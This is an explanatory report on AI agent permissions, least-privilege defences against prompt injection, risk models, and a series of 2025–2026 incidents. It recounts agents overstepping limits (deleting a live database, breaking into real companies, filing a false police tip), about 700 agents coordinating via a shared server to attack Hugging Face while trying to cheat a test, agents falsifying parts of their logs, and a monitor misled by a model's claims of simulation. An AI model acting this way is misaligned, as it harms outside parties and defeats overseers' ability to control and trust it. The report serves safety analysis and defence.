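In a hypothetical example, a programming agent accidentally prints a token in a public log. The token gives access to only two systems, but each system may contain credentials for others.

| What the attacker does | Systems within reach |
|---|---|
| Uses the token to open the code repository and the task tracker | 2 |
| Finds a key to the build system, which tests and releases software, in the repository's settings file | 3 |
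| Finds cloud credentials in the build system that open the live servers and the backups | 5 |
| Finds the customer database's password on a live server | 6 |

A review of the token's permissions would show only two of the six systems it can be used to reach. An agent can also use credentials found in one system to reach another without an attacker's involvement, as GPT-6 Astra did in OpenAI's simulation when it took a key from a service's settings to read Slack messages.

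Removing the build system's key from the settings file would reduce the reach to two systems if the token can only read code. If it can also change code, the attacker could add commands that the build system runs with its own, broader permissions. Goel warns about this kind of indirect access. The company would also need someone to approve changes before the build system runs them.

The damage also depends on how long the token works. If it has $L$ hours left before it expires, the company takes $D$ hours to notice the leak, and revoking the token takes another $V$ hours, the attacker can use it for

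$$\min(L,\;D+V)$$

hours. A key that never expires, in a leak that takes 20 days to notice and 4 hours to fix, gives the attacker 484 hours. A one-hour token gives at most one hour, however slowly the company reacts. By comparison, the fastest successful attack in AISI's Zero Energy test took more than five hours.

An hour is still long enough to copy a database or create a new account. A thief who also steals the credential that renews the token can keep their access after it expires. NIST recommends tying tokens to a cryptographic key held by the legitimate program, so a stolen token is useless without the key.

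Withdrawing access is harder when an agent has passed some of its authority to sub-agents, because their tokens may keep working after the company revokes the main agent's. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "orphaned instances", sub-agents that keep running after someone has shut down the agent that supervised them. If the main agent stops within a minute but its sub-agents hold one-hour tokens, fully revoking access may take an hour. Limiting the number of requests per token also helps, because a fast agent can do a great deal in an hour.

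### Permissions that are safe only when separate

Checking each agent's permissions separately can miss what several agents can do together. An agent that lacks a permission may be able to ask another agent that has it to act on its behalf. Limiting a chain of agents to the permissions they all share prevents this, but that limit can't apply to approvals, because an approver needs authority that the requester lacks.

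*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes a way to find risky combinations. In one example, an agent requests access to a restricted item and writes the evidence for its request, and a second agent reads the evidence and decides whether to approve it. A review of their permissions would not reveal a problem, because neither agent can both request and approve access. But if an attacker hijacks the first agent, it can in effect approve its own request by writing evidence that misleads the second agent or contains hidden instructions.

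Parisel arranges a company's systems in a tree, with the whole company at the top and individual systems at the bottom. The distance between two different systems is

$$d=F\times 2^{-(2D+1)},$$

where $D$ is the depth of the smallest part of the company that contains both, and $F$ is a weight between 1 and 2 for how sensitive they are. In his example, finance and engineering both belong to operations, one level below the top. With $D=1$ and $F=1.75$, the distance between a finance system and an engineering system is about 0.22. Two systems in different parts of finance have $D=2$, so their distance is only about 0.05.

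The method then draws a link from one agent to another if their permissions span at least a chosen distance, here 0.22, and either the two can communicate or the first can write something the second can read. Separately, an agent's permissions, together with those of any agents it can influence, may not span more than 0.5.

Both agents in the example stay within the 0.5 limit, but the method still flags the pair because the requester can influence the agent that controls its access. It also flags when an agent that approves access can influence the agent that receives it, and when linked agents together reach areas the company wants to keep apart.

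Because the method relies on distance, it can miss risky combinations of permissions within one department. If both agents worked only within finance, their permissions could span at most about 0.06, too little for the method to link or flag them. But someone who can both request and approve a payment in a single department is a standard fraud risk. A lower threshold would catch this case but also produce more links for people to review.

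Parisel acknowledges several other limits. The method assigns zero distance between reading a file and deleting it, because both actions concern the same system. It also ignores the order and timing of actions. A flag shows that a combination needs review, not that the agents could carry out an attack. The paper uses an invented company as its example and doesn't test whether flagged combinations lead to more incidents at real companies.

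### What does least privilege cost in completed tasks?

Least privilege means giving an agent only the permissions its task needs, for only as long as it needs them. It would matter less if models reliably left unnecessary permissions unused. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tested this with 500 prompt-injection attacks on each of four models in each of two agent designs. On average, 91% of the attacks succeeded in one design and 79% in the other. GPT-5 was among the models above 90%. Newer models resist injection better, but when a model fails, the harm can depend heavily on its permissions.

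Shi, He and colleagues (2025) built Progent, a system that checks every tool call against a list of rules. A language model writes the rules for each task and updates them as the agent learns more, but an ordinary program enforces them and checks each update. The program automatically applies updates that reduce the agent's permissions and sends those that expand them for approval.

In one example, a user asks an agent to follow a to-do list in an email from Alice. At first, the agent is only permitted to search for that email. The list includes summarising recent emails and posting the summary on Slack, so the system requests approval to add the permissions for those tasks. One of the emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. No rule allows the agent to send email, so the system blocks the attempt, but the agent can still post the summary.

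The researchers tested Progent on two sets of prompt-injection attacks, AgentDojo and ASB.

| Test and model | Attack success without Progent | Attack success with Progent |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| ASB, GPT-4o | 70.3% | 3.9% |
| AgentDojo, Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.8% | 0.5% |

Without an attack, agents completed about as many tasks as before, though some models completed marginally fewer. Under attack, they completed more because fewer attacks diverted them. A cruder defence that removed whole tools reduced task completion more and stopped fewer attacks.

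Progent's main results come from a setting that approved every expansion of permissions automatically, so they don't depend on a careful user, but they also don't test the promise that permissions can't grow without approval. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. Ordinary users would probably do worse, given how few of Anthropic's testers refused a clearly dangerous command. Progent at least requests approval less often, since only 6% of rule updates on AgentDojo needed it.

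*SkillScope* also reports a large benefit at little cost. Its restrictions reduced the number of excessive actions by 89% while preserving legitimate tasks.

These tests may understate how often permission rules would stop an agent from finishing long tasks. Suppose the rules wrongly block 1% of the actions an agent needs, and each such block ends the task. If nothing else went wrong, the agent would complete 95% of five-step tasks but only 13% of 200-step tasks. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends measuring wrongly blocked actions, delays and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented.

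It can also be unclear what minimum set of permissions an agent needs. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, organise tool calls into a hierarchy of permissions and look for the smallest set that covers a user's request. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that MiniScope uses a cost formula to choose between candidates and doesn't discuss whether there is only one best answer.

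For example, a company could let an agent add a report to a shared folder by giving it permission to edit everything in that folder, or permission to create files anywhere on the drive but read none of them. Neither permission includes the other. The first puts the folder's existing contents at risk, while the second lets a hijacked agent plant files across the drive. The better choice depends on what the company keeps on the drive.

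The permissions an agent needs may also change during a task. Booth and colleagues ask how a company can establish least privilege when it can't fully predict what an agent will have to do. An agent can start with few permissions and request more as needed, but NIST warns that people who receive too many requests start approving them without thinking.

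## What do real incidents show?

Six incidents between July 2025 and October 2026 involved agents or AI tools with access to real systems. Several happened almost entirely because the AI had more access than it needed. In the others, the models' skill or the people behind the attack mattered more, and tighter permissions might have helped less.

### Access that nobody meant to give

Replit sells a programming agent that builds and runs apps from plain-language requests. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was trying it out when the agent deleted his app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. He had told it to change nothing without his permission. Lemkin discovered the loss while still working with the agent. It told him he couldn't restore the data, but he restored it himself.

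The agent needed no special skill to do this. It was one copy working for one customer, but it could write to the live database when Lemkin wanted no changes at all. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, announced in response that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. With that separation, the agent could have destroyed only test data even if it ignored its instructions, so this change would have reduced the harm most.

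Claude models did more damage with access that their developer didn't know they had. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, July 2026) reported that three models had broken into real organisations during hacking tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) added a fourth case. In each test, Claude had to find hidden text on a fictional company's machine. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open.

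In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional company, reached several hundred rows of live data and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used one security company's leaked credentials to enter its database. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then concluded that the target was real and stopped. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task.

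Each of these seven runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours and used a single copy of the model, without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic builds into its products. In the three cases reported in July, Claude used basic methods and found no complex flaws, but it did need persistence. Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions, many of them attempts to register an account to publish the package. An agent that lost track of its goal after an hour would have done much less harm with the same access.

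Anthropic believes that cutting the internet connection would have prevented all four cases. A clearer instruction would have been less dependable. When Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run and inserted a reminder of which systems were in scope, the model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time if it had taken three more turns since then.

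When a test needs the internet, testers can't cut the connection, so they have to rely on monitoring and on the model to limit its own actions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions such a test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online.

### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases on live websites, some belonging to US government agencies. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* gives several examples. Claude Mythos Preview ran commands on a university's server after the public tool it was using returned an error. Mythos 5 twice obtained data that normally costs money. An unreleased model submitted a real government form after the practice copy failed to load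 or the model closed it by accident.

The best-known case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Anthropic had asked it to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July 2026 it came to a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the tip form. The model wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description near a street named on the page, although the page described no suspect. The site marked the tip as spam, so it never reached homicide investigators.

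The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes Anthropic's account of the instructions. They barred Claude from logging in, opening accounts, giving out personal data, buying things or sending anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms.

Adding form submissions to the list might not have been enough. In another test, Anthropic told Haiku 4.5 to stop before the final submission, and it still submitted several times because it expected one more confirmation page. Software that blocked all submissions to real sites would have prevented both errors, and an agent can practise filling in forms just as well on copies of those sites.

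Anthropic has gone further and cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. That wouldn't have prevented one of the two cases in which Mythos 5 obtained paid data, because a company researcher was using the model outside any evaluation at the time.

### Seven hundred agents against one company

The intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, began with unintended access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how it grew out of ExploitGym, the test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was running the test on GPT-5.6 Sol and on an unreleased research model of similar size, with reduced safeguards. Each agent was supposed to work alone and offline, but all of them could install software from one shared server that could reach the internet.

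The agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the server to get online and also used the server as a message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The AI agents started with 14 Hugging Face users' credentials that were exposed online. According to OpenAI's technical report, they then ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) found no tampering with its public models and datasets. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits its autonomous AI models also compromised credentials on other platforms* reports that the agents also used exposed credentials for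 four accounts on other services, two of which gave read-only access.

The agents attacked Hugging Face, without being asked to, while looking for a way to cheat on the test. Most already had the answer, but they believed a grader would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents had little reason to stop when their task was impossible and they had no acceptable way to give up.

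The incident also shows why multiplying one agent's failure rate by the number of copies can mislead. The agents shared discoveries, divided up the work and talked each other out of their doubts. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because it had no authority. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation. A few agents read the board, decided the attack was wrong and left.

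OpenAI found several changes that might have reduced the harm. Running the models with ChatGPT's usual scaffold and instructions can make them more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in this test. If that reduction had applied equally to every agent, about seven would still have attacked, though so few might never have found each other. OpenAI also says its current monitoring of the models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

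Removing the shared server would probably have been the most useful single change. One agent that had taken control of the machine hosting its sandbox tried to reach the internet directly, and OpenAI's network controls blocked it until it found a way through the server. The agents also exchanged messages through that server. Without it, agents this capable might still have found another way out, but each would have had to look for it alone. Unlike adding the usual safeguards, removing the server would still have let the test measure what the models can do.

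### People with agents, and people against them

In two of the incidents, people meant to do harm. Anthropic (2026) labels people it has seen abusing AI "GTG", short for Generative Threat Group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group GTG-1002 worked for the Chinese state. It used the programming agent Claude Code and ordinary security tools against about thirty organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed successful break-ins at only a handful of them.

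Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points in each attack. That percentage doesn't measure control, because someone who chooses the targets and approves each theft may do a tenth of the work and still make every important decision. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented credentials, so the attackers had to check its results.

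The group chose Claude's tools and permissions itself, so applying least privilege to the agent could not have helped. Earlier detection by Anthropic, which controlled the model, is the change most likely to have reduced the harm. A company can detect misuse this way only if attackers depend on it for the model and it can see what they are doing. If a group ran an open-weight model on its own machines, only the victims could detect the attack.

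The theft of about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, in late October 2026 was far more costly. The Record reported in November that the FBI blamed North Korea. According to Futurism's report on Binance's own investigation, the hackers spent months preparing, which included sham job interviews and hijacking an AI tool. Ori Segal, a security executive, argued in The Jerusalem Post that this tool, which belonged to Binance, was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

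Segal is probably right that people could have carried out the other steps, since sham job interviews are an old trick. It is harder to know whether the thieves used AI to prepare them, because investigators mostly see what happens on the victim's systems. When Hugging Face disclosed its intrusion, it still didn't know which model had attacked it.

Anthropic measures AI's effect on an attack as "uplift", the harm done with AI compared with the harm the same people would have done without it. By that measure, the Binance attackers may have gained little from any AI of their own, but the company's tool gave them one more way in. Limiting the tool's permissions would have been sensible, though a group that had spent months preparing might have found another route. A cap on transfers that neither the tool nor any one employee could lift would probably have saved more money, because it limits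 the loss however the thieves get in.

### How long did it take to notice?

Lemkin noticed his missing database almost at once because he was watching. Most of the other incidents happened unobserved and took days to months to detect.

Anthropic found its first three intrusions on 24 July 2026, one day after it began looking. The earliest of these dated from April, so they had gone unnoticed for up to about three months. Anthropic didn't find the fourth, from January, until August. The two victims it had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed anything either. By contrast, the package registry's automatic security checks removed Mythos 5's malicious package within about an hour, though nobody at Anthropic knew about it until the July review.

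The false police tip went undiscovered for 72 days, and Anthropic took another nine to tell the police. The department called the delay unacceptable. The tip did no damage in that time, but only because a spam filter had caught it. If it had reached a detective, he or she could have wasted a lot of work on it in those 81 days.

OpenAI's delay is harder to state as one number because its staff saw parts of the problem several times.

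| Date in 2026 | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to the test and the message board, and the on-call staff advise that they need not stop the run |
| 5 July | A second alert leads OpenAI to take the server offline, and it resumes the tests two days later |
| 11 July | Agents first run commands on Hugging Face's systems |
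| 13–15 July | Hugging Face detects the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion has affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems starts a new investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the intrusion |

OpenAI made the connection nine days after the first command on Hugging Face's systems and about eight weeks after the first sighting of the message board. A better alarm alone would not have removed that delay, because the alert on 27 June worked but the people who responded let the run continue. OpenAI now expects staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

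Thirty minutes is a sensible limit given how fast the agents moved. In less than 13 hours, over a weekend, they went from running code in one place to having administrator-level access across several groups of Hugging Face's machines. The Decoder reports about 17,600 actions in two and a half days, or roughly one every 12 seconds. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week.

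Safeguards against misuse also hindered the response. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run itself, and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days.

The Claude tests suggest that live monitors would have caught the problem sooner. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught this behaviour when the company tried them on the incidents. Another set of monitors, which reads the model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case. The model had written repeatedly that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. A monitor that judges the model's actions is harder to mislead this way.

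### Why incidents can't give a rate

To calculate how often agents cause harm, we need to know how many runs gave them the chance to cause it but ended without harm. Published incident reports almost never include that count. Anthropic's July review comes closest, with six harmful runs among 141,006 in which Claude could have obtained internet access, or about one in 23,500.

This figure is a poor estimate of the chance that Claude attacks someone when it gets online by accident, because many of those runs probably never had a working connection or gave the model no reason to look outside the test. When Anthropic simulated the central features of the Mythos 5 case, the model took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The rate depends almost entirely on which runs go into the denominator, and neither figure measures ordinary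 use.

The numerator is uncertain too. If $N$ incidents occur, people notice a share $d$ of them and disclose a share $q$ of those they notice, the public learns of

$$N\times d\times q.$$

Six published cases could mean 12 incidents in total if people notice half of them and disclose all they notice. If people notice a tenth and disclose half of those, the total would be 120. Nobody knows what share is noticed or what share of those is disclosed, and both change over time. Anthropic started its review because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, so the cluster of reports from July to October 2026 partly reflects how hard companies were looking.

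Even a determined search can miss cases. Anthropic's first review overlooked a set of transcripts with internet access, including the January case. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found nothing else as severe. This is fairly good evidence that such intrusions were rare in Anthropic's own testing, but it doesn't cover customers' use or developers that have never done such a search.

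Four of the six incidents are public mainly because Anthropic or OpenAI reported on its own models. Ranking developers by their published incidents would penalize those that look for incidents and disclose them. The company with the most to lose also often writes the first account, which it may later revise. In July, Anthropic said its three cases were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because Claude had believed it was in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased and that they had acted recklessly.

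New experiments led to the change. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of the model's own actions one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of these results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence about 1% of the time. In July, Anthropic had also been encouraged by the research model that stopped when it realised its target was real. When the company reran that case from earlier points, the model usually carried on attacking, which shows that a single incident can end better than the same situation usually would.

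Outside investigators can correct a company's account only as far as their access allows. Two investigators from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI set the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. The investigation did not cover the earlier training incidents, the later attack on OpenAI's own network or the company's response. The team had about 1,300 very long transcripts and used AI agents for much of the reading, though it describes these agents as often unreliable. In roughly 7% of the transcripts the team evaluated, the agents being investigated had falsified small parts of the record, so even a complete log may not show exactly what happened.

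GTG-1002 is even harder to check, because Anthropic published no technical traces that other investigators could compare with their own. The campaign's existence seems well supported, but Anthropic is the only source for the 80 to 90% figure.

Incidents are most useful as evidence of what is possible and which safeguards are missing. For example, Anthropic had never tested models with hacking exercises that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted scope. It now runs such tests because Mythos 5 encountered a similar situation by accident.

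The last column of this table is a judgement, since nobody can rerun a whole incident with one thing changed.

| Incident | What the system could do | Tools and permissions | Copies and targets | Time to notice | Change that would have helped most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Routine programming | Write access to a live database | One agent, one customer | Almost at once | Separate test and live databases |
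| GTG-1002, September 2025 | Most of the work of an intrusion, with errors | Security tools chosen by the attackers | About 30 targets, a handful breached | Start date not published; about ten days to map the campaign | Earlier detection by Anthropic |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Find and combine unknown flaws | Shared server with a route to the internet, then stolen credentials | About 700 attacking agents, one main target | Up to four days for Hugging Face, nine for OpenAI | No shared server |
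| Claude intrusions, disclosed July to September 2026 | Basic hacking with great persistence | Internet access left open by mistake | Seven runs, one copy in each | Up to about seven months | A closed internet connection |
| Live websites, disclosed October 2026 | Ordinary web use, and in one case exploiting a simple flaw | Live web access, including forms | Separate runs on several sites | 72 days for the police tip | No submissions to real sites |
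| Binance, October 2026 | Little that was new, according to Segal | Binance's own AI tool, hijacked | One company, $6.3 billion | Months of preparation before the theft | A transfer cap that no single tool or person could lift |

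## How can the measurements be combined into a risk estimate?

An operator can't calculate a rate of harm from published incidents, so they have to estimate it by splitting the rate into factors, estimating each one and multiplying them. Accidents and misuse need different risk models, because an agent makes mistakes while working, whereas an attacker picks a target and keeps trying.

### A model for accidents

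Suppose an operator's agents carry out $N$ tasks a day. The expected loss per year is

$$365\times N\times v\times a\times m\times L.$$

Here $v$ is the violation rate, the share of tasks in which the agent does something seriously wrong, and $a$ is the share of tasks in which it has dangerous access, such as permission to change a live database. The term $m$ is the share of violations that nobody catches in time, and $L$ is the average loss from each resulting harmful event.

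In this invented example, a company's agents do 20,000 tasks a day and commit violations in 0.06% of them, or 12 a day. The agents have dangerous access in 5% of tasks, which leaves 0.6 dangerous violations a day. The company misses 20% of these, so 0.12 harmful events occur a day, or about 44 a year. At $10,000 each, they cost the company about $440,000 a year.

| Change | Harmful events per year |
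|---|---|
| None | 44 |
| Twice as many tasks | 88 |
| Half the violation rate (0.03%) | 22 |
| Half the share missed (10%) | 22 |
| A tenth of the dangerous access (0.5%) | 4.4 |

A tenfold cut in any of the factors would bring the total down to 4.4, so restricting access lowers the estimate no more than an equal cut elsewhere. The argument for restricting access first is that a company can often remove permissions itself, but usually has to wait for the developer to make a better-behaved model. In OpenAI's simulation, GPT-6 Astra's rate of serious flags was slightly less than half that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Cutting the violation rate tenfold would take about three improvements of that size.

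### A model for misuse

An attacker's money limits the number of attempts. If $B$ is the budget and $c$ is the cost per success in a test without safeguards or defenders, the expected number of successful attacks is

$$\frac{B}{c}\times g\times e\times d.$$

The variable $g$ is the chance that the attacker can get a capable model to help at all, which is close to 1 if an open-weight model is good enough. The variable $e$ is the share of targets where the attacker gets an initial foothold, and $d$ is the share of attacks that defenders fail to stop.

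A typical run in AISI's Zero Energy test cost $168, so an attacker with $100,000 could pay for 595 simulated break-ins. With invented values of 50% for $g$, 20% for $e$ and 10% for $d$, about six real attacks would succeed. To estimate the total damage, we would also need the number of such attackers and the average loss per attack.

Costs other than tokens also belong in $c$. If each attempt also uses up $5,000 of preparation, the same budget covers only 19 attempts, and the expected number of successes falls from six to 0.2.

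### Measured terms and guesses

| Term | Best evidence | How far it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks per day | The operator's own records | Measured |
| Violation rate | 0.063% in 54,218 simulated tasks for GPT-6 Astra | Measured for work by OpenAI's staff, a guess elsewhere |
| Dangerous access | A list of each agent's tools and permissions | Measurable, but companies rarely publish it |
| Share missed | Tests with planted violations | Covers only known kinds of violation |
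| Loss per event | Past incidents | Few cases, with losses of very different sizes |
| Cost per success | $168 on Zero Energy | Measured on one simulated network |
| Safeguards | Tests of how often people get round them | Changes with each new method of attack |
| Initial entry | Little, since a set-up error gave Zero Energy's agents extra access | A guess |
| Active defence | GPT-6 Astra's 52% success on Irregular's evasion challenges | A guess for real defenders |

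In the misuse model, the guesses add far more uncertainty than the measurement. If $g$ could be anywhere from 10% to 100%, $e$ from 5% to 50%, and $d$ from 1% to 50%, the same $100,000 could buy anywhere from 0.03 to about 150 successful attacks. Measuring the $168 more precisely would hardly narrow that range.

The share of violations missed is probably the weakest term in the accident model, because a company can't count violations it never finds. Suppose monitors catch 80 out of 100 violations in time, a later audit finds 5 more and the other 15 stay hidden. The company would calculate that it had missed 5 out of 85, or 6%, when the true share is 20%. Even a dedicated search can miss some violations, as Anthropic's first review missed the January break-in.

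### From benchmark scores to damage in dollars

When data are missing, researchers can ask experts. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, used expert estimates to connect benchmark scores to the yearly economic damage from cyberattacks. Their method has six steps:

1. Choose attack scenarios. They settled on nine, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states.
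2. Split each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. The chance of success is itself a product of steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods.
3. Estimate each factor for a world without useful AI, mostly from data a few years old.
4. Choose benchmarks to stand for AI's ability. They used Cybench and BountyBench, a set of 40 real flaws from programmes that pay people to report them.
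5. Ask experts what each factor would be if attackers had an AI that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine the answers by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for each factor from one expert's range, multiplies the values and repeats this many times, which gives a spread of possible damage instead of one figure.

Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts invited made estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on smaller companies. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay within that range. They then discussed and revised their answers. The scenario had ten factors and five levels of difficulty, so each expert had to make 50 estimates in each round. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts.

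Expected damage was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase in amateur phishing. Damage increased further if the AI could solve all the benchmark tasks. No single factor explained most of the increase across the scenarios.

The two decreases, in state espionage and ransomware against large companies, show how fragile the results are. The simulated experts argued that AI tools would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, which is possible. But they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline without AI. This removed some of the rare, very large losses that had raised the baseline's average, so expected damage could fall even if AI made no difference to the attackers.

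Murray and colleagues compared the simulated experts with the real ones on the ransomware scenario. The two groups' probability estimates differed by only 6% on average. But the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower, and the estimated increases in total damage could differ more than tenfold. The human experts weren't fully reliable either. One gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, apparently without noticing, and another gave the same estimate for every level of difficulty.

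Murray and colleagues suggest using their numbers to compare risks and advise against basing decisions on the exact values. Some of those comparisons also seem doubtful, because the shape of the simulated experts' ranges may have turned an increase into a decrease. The study's lasting value is more likely to be its method, which lets a critic replace one estimate and see how the total changes.

The estimate is also easy to update when a new model scores higher. In the study, the best AI solved 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. But the scale ends at the hardest task the researchers chose, so it can't distinguish between models that solve every task. Harder benchmarks would require new estimates from the experts.

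### Which part of an attack has become cheap?

Another approach is to measure what attacks cost the attacker. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) argued that the main danger of AI in hacking is a sudden fall in the cost of attack stages that used to take skilled people months. They proposed tracking these costs as economists track inflation, with a basket of typical attacks instead of typical purchases.

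They started with more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's threat analysts had catalogued from more than 20 countries. They used these to define seven typical kinds of attack and looked for the bottlenecks in each. A bottleneck is a stage that takes attackers a lot of time, labour or expertise, or that they can't easily repeat on a large scale.

A hypothetical attacker spends $50,000 on finding a software flaw, $5,000 on moving through the victim's network and $20,000 on avoiding detection. If AI cuts the cost of finding the flaw to $500, the whole attack costs $25,500 instead of $75,000, and attacks that bring in $40,000 become profitable. Making flaws even cheaper to find would make little difference, because avoiding detection now accounts for most of the total.

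Google DeepMind also wrote 50 new challenges covering different stages of an attack. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model from early 2025, solved 12 of them, including 4 of the 28 medium ones, but none of the 12 hard ones. It succeeded in 16% of 1,270 runs. The researchers concluded that it could neither carry out a complete attack nor give much help with a serious one.

That conclusion didn't hold for later models, as the GTG-1002 campaign and the Zero Energy results showed.

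The framework itself has held up better. Rodriguez and colleagues warned that testers were paying too little attention to how AI could help attackers avoid detection. Irregular has since tested this and found that AI is much worse at evasion than at exploitation. If real attacks follow the same pattern, avoiding detection is now the bottleneck for attackers, and defenders may gain most from noticing intruders sooner.

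Murray and colleagues based their scenarios on Google DeepMind's list of attack types. They had to add to it because an entry such as phishing describes only one step of an attack, and the damage depends on what the attacker does next.

### When the factors move together

The accident model multiplies averages, which gives the right answer only if the factors are independent. They probably aren't. An agent with access to live systems may have longer and harder tasks, which give it more chances to go wrong and are more difficult to review. In this invented example, the company has the same averages as before:

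| | Tasks with dangerous access | Other tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks per day | 1,000 | 19,000 | 20,000 |
| Violations per day | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| Violations missed per day | 1.5 | 0.9 | 2.4 |

The overall violation rate is still 0.06%, agents still have dangerous access in 5% of tasks, and the company still misses 20% of violations. But 1.5 missed violations a day now involve dangerous access. That makes about 548 harmful events a year, more than 12 times the original estimate.

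The company can correct this error by measuring the violation rate and the share of violations missed separately for tasks with dangerous access. The rate in those tasks is 0.3%, and the company misses half of the violations. Multiplying these figures by the 1,000 tasks gives the correct estimate of 1.5 missed violations. This requires a larger test because a random sample of all tasks would contain few with dangerous access.

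The factors can also change together. Suppose a new model halves the violation rate. Because people see fewer mistakes, they give the model dangerous access in 15% of tasks instead of 5%. They also review its work less carefully, so the share of violations they miss rises from 20% to 30%. Harmful events more than double, from 44 to 99 a year, even though the model's benchmark score is safer. An operator that gives a new model more access therefore needs to recalculate the whole risk estimate.

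Murray and colleagues accounted for dependence between the steps of an attack by asking experts for conditional probabilities. Suppose an attack has two steps, and an attacker always completes both at the half of companies with weak security but fails at both everywhere else. Each step succeeds 50% of the time, so multiplying the two rates gives 25%, although the whole attack succeeds 50% of the time. If an expert instead estimates how often the second step succeeds after the first has succeeded, the calculation is 50% × 100%, which gives the correct rate. This helps only if the expert can judge how the steps are related.

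### Adversaries change their methods

Attackers look for whatever a company has failed to protect, so an average over past attacks can underestimate the risk. Suppose hidden instructions succeed against an agent 1% of the time when attackers send them by email and 10% of the time when they put them in shared documents. If attackers use both methods equally often, 5.5% of attacks succeed. If they learn that shared documents work better and use only those, 10% succeed, even though the agent hasn't changed. A safer estimate uses the success rate of the most effective known method, but even that may be too low if an untested method works better.

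A forecast can be too high if it ignores how defenders adapt. Murray and colleagues left new defences out of their model because they expected attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. They acknowledge that cybercrime changes quickly. The ransomware group Cl0p, for instance, used to both steal and encrypt its victims' data, but now increasingly only steals it. A forecast therefore needs a date and regular revision, and one that looks several years ahead depends mostly on guesses about how attackers and defenders will respond.

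### Rare disasters dominate the average

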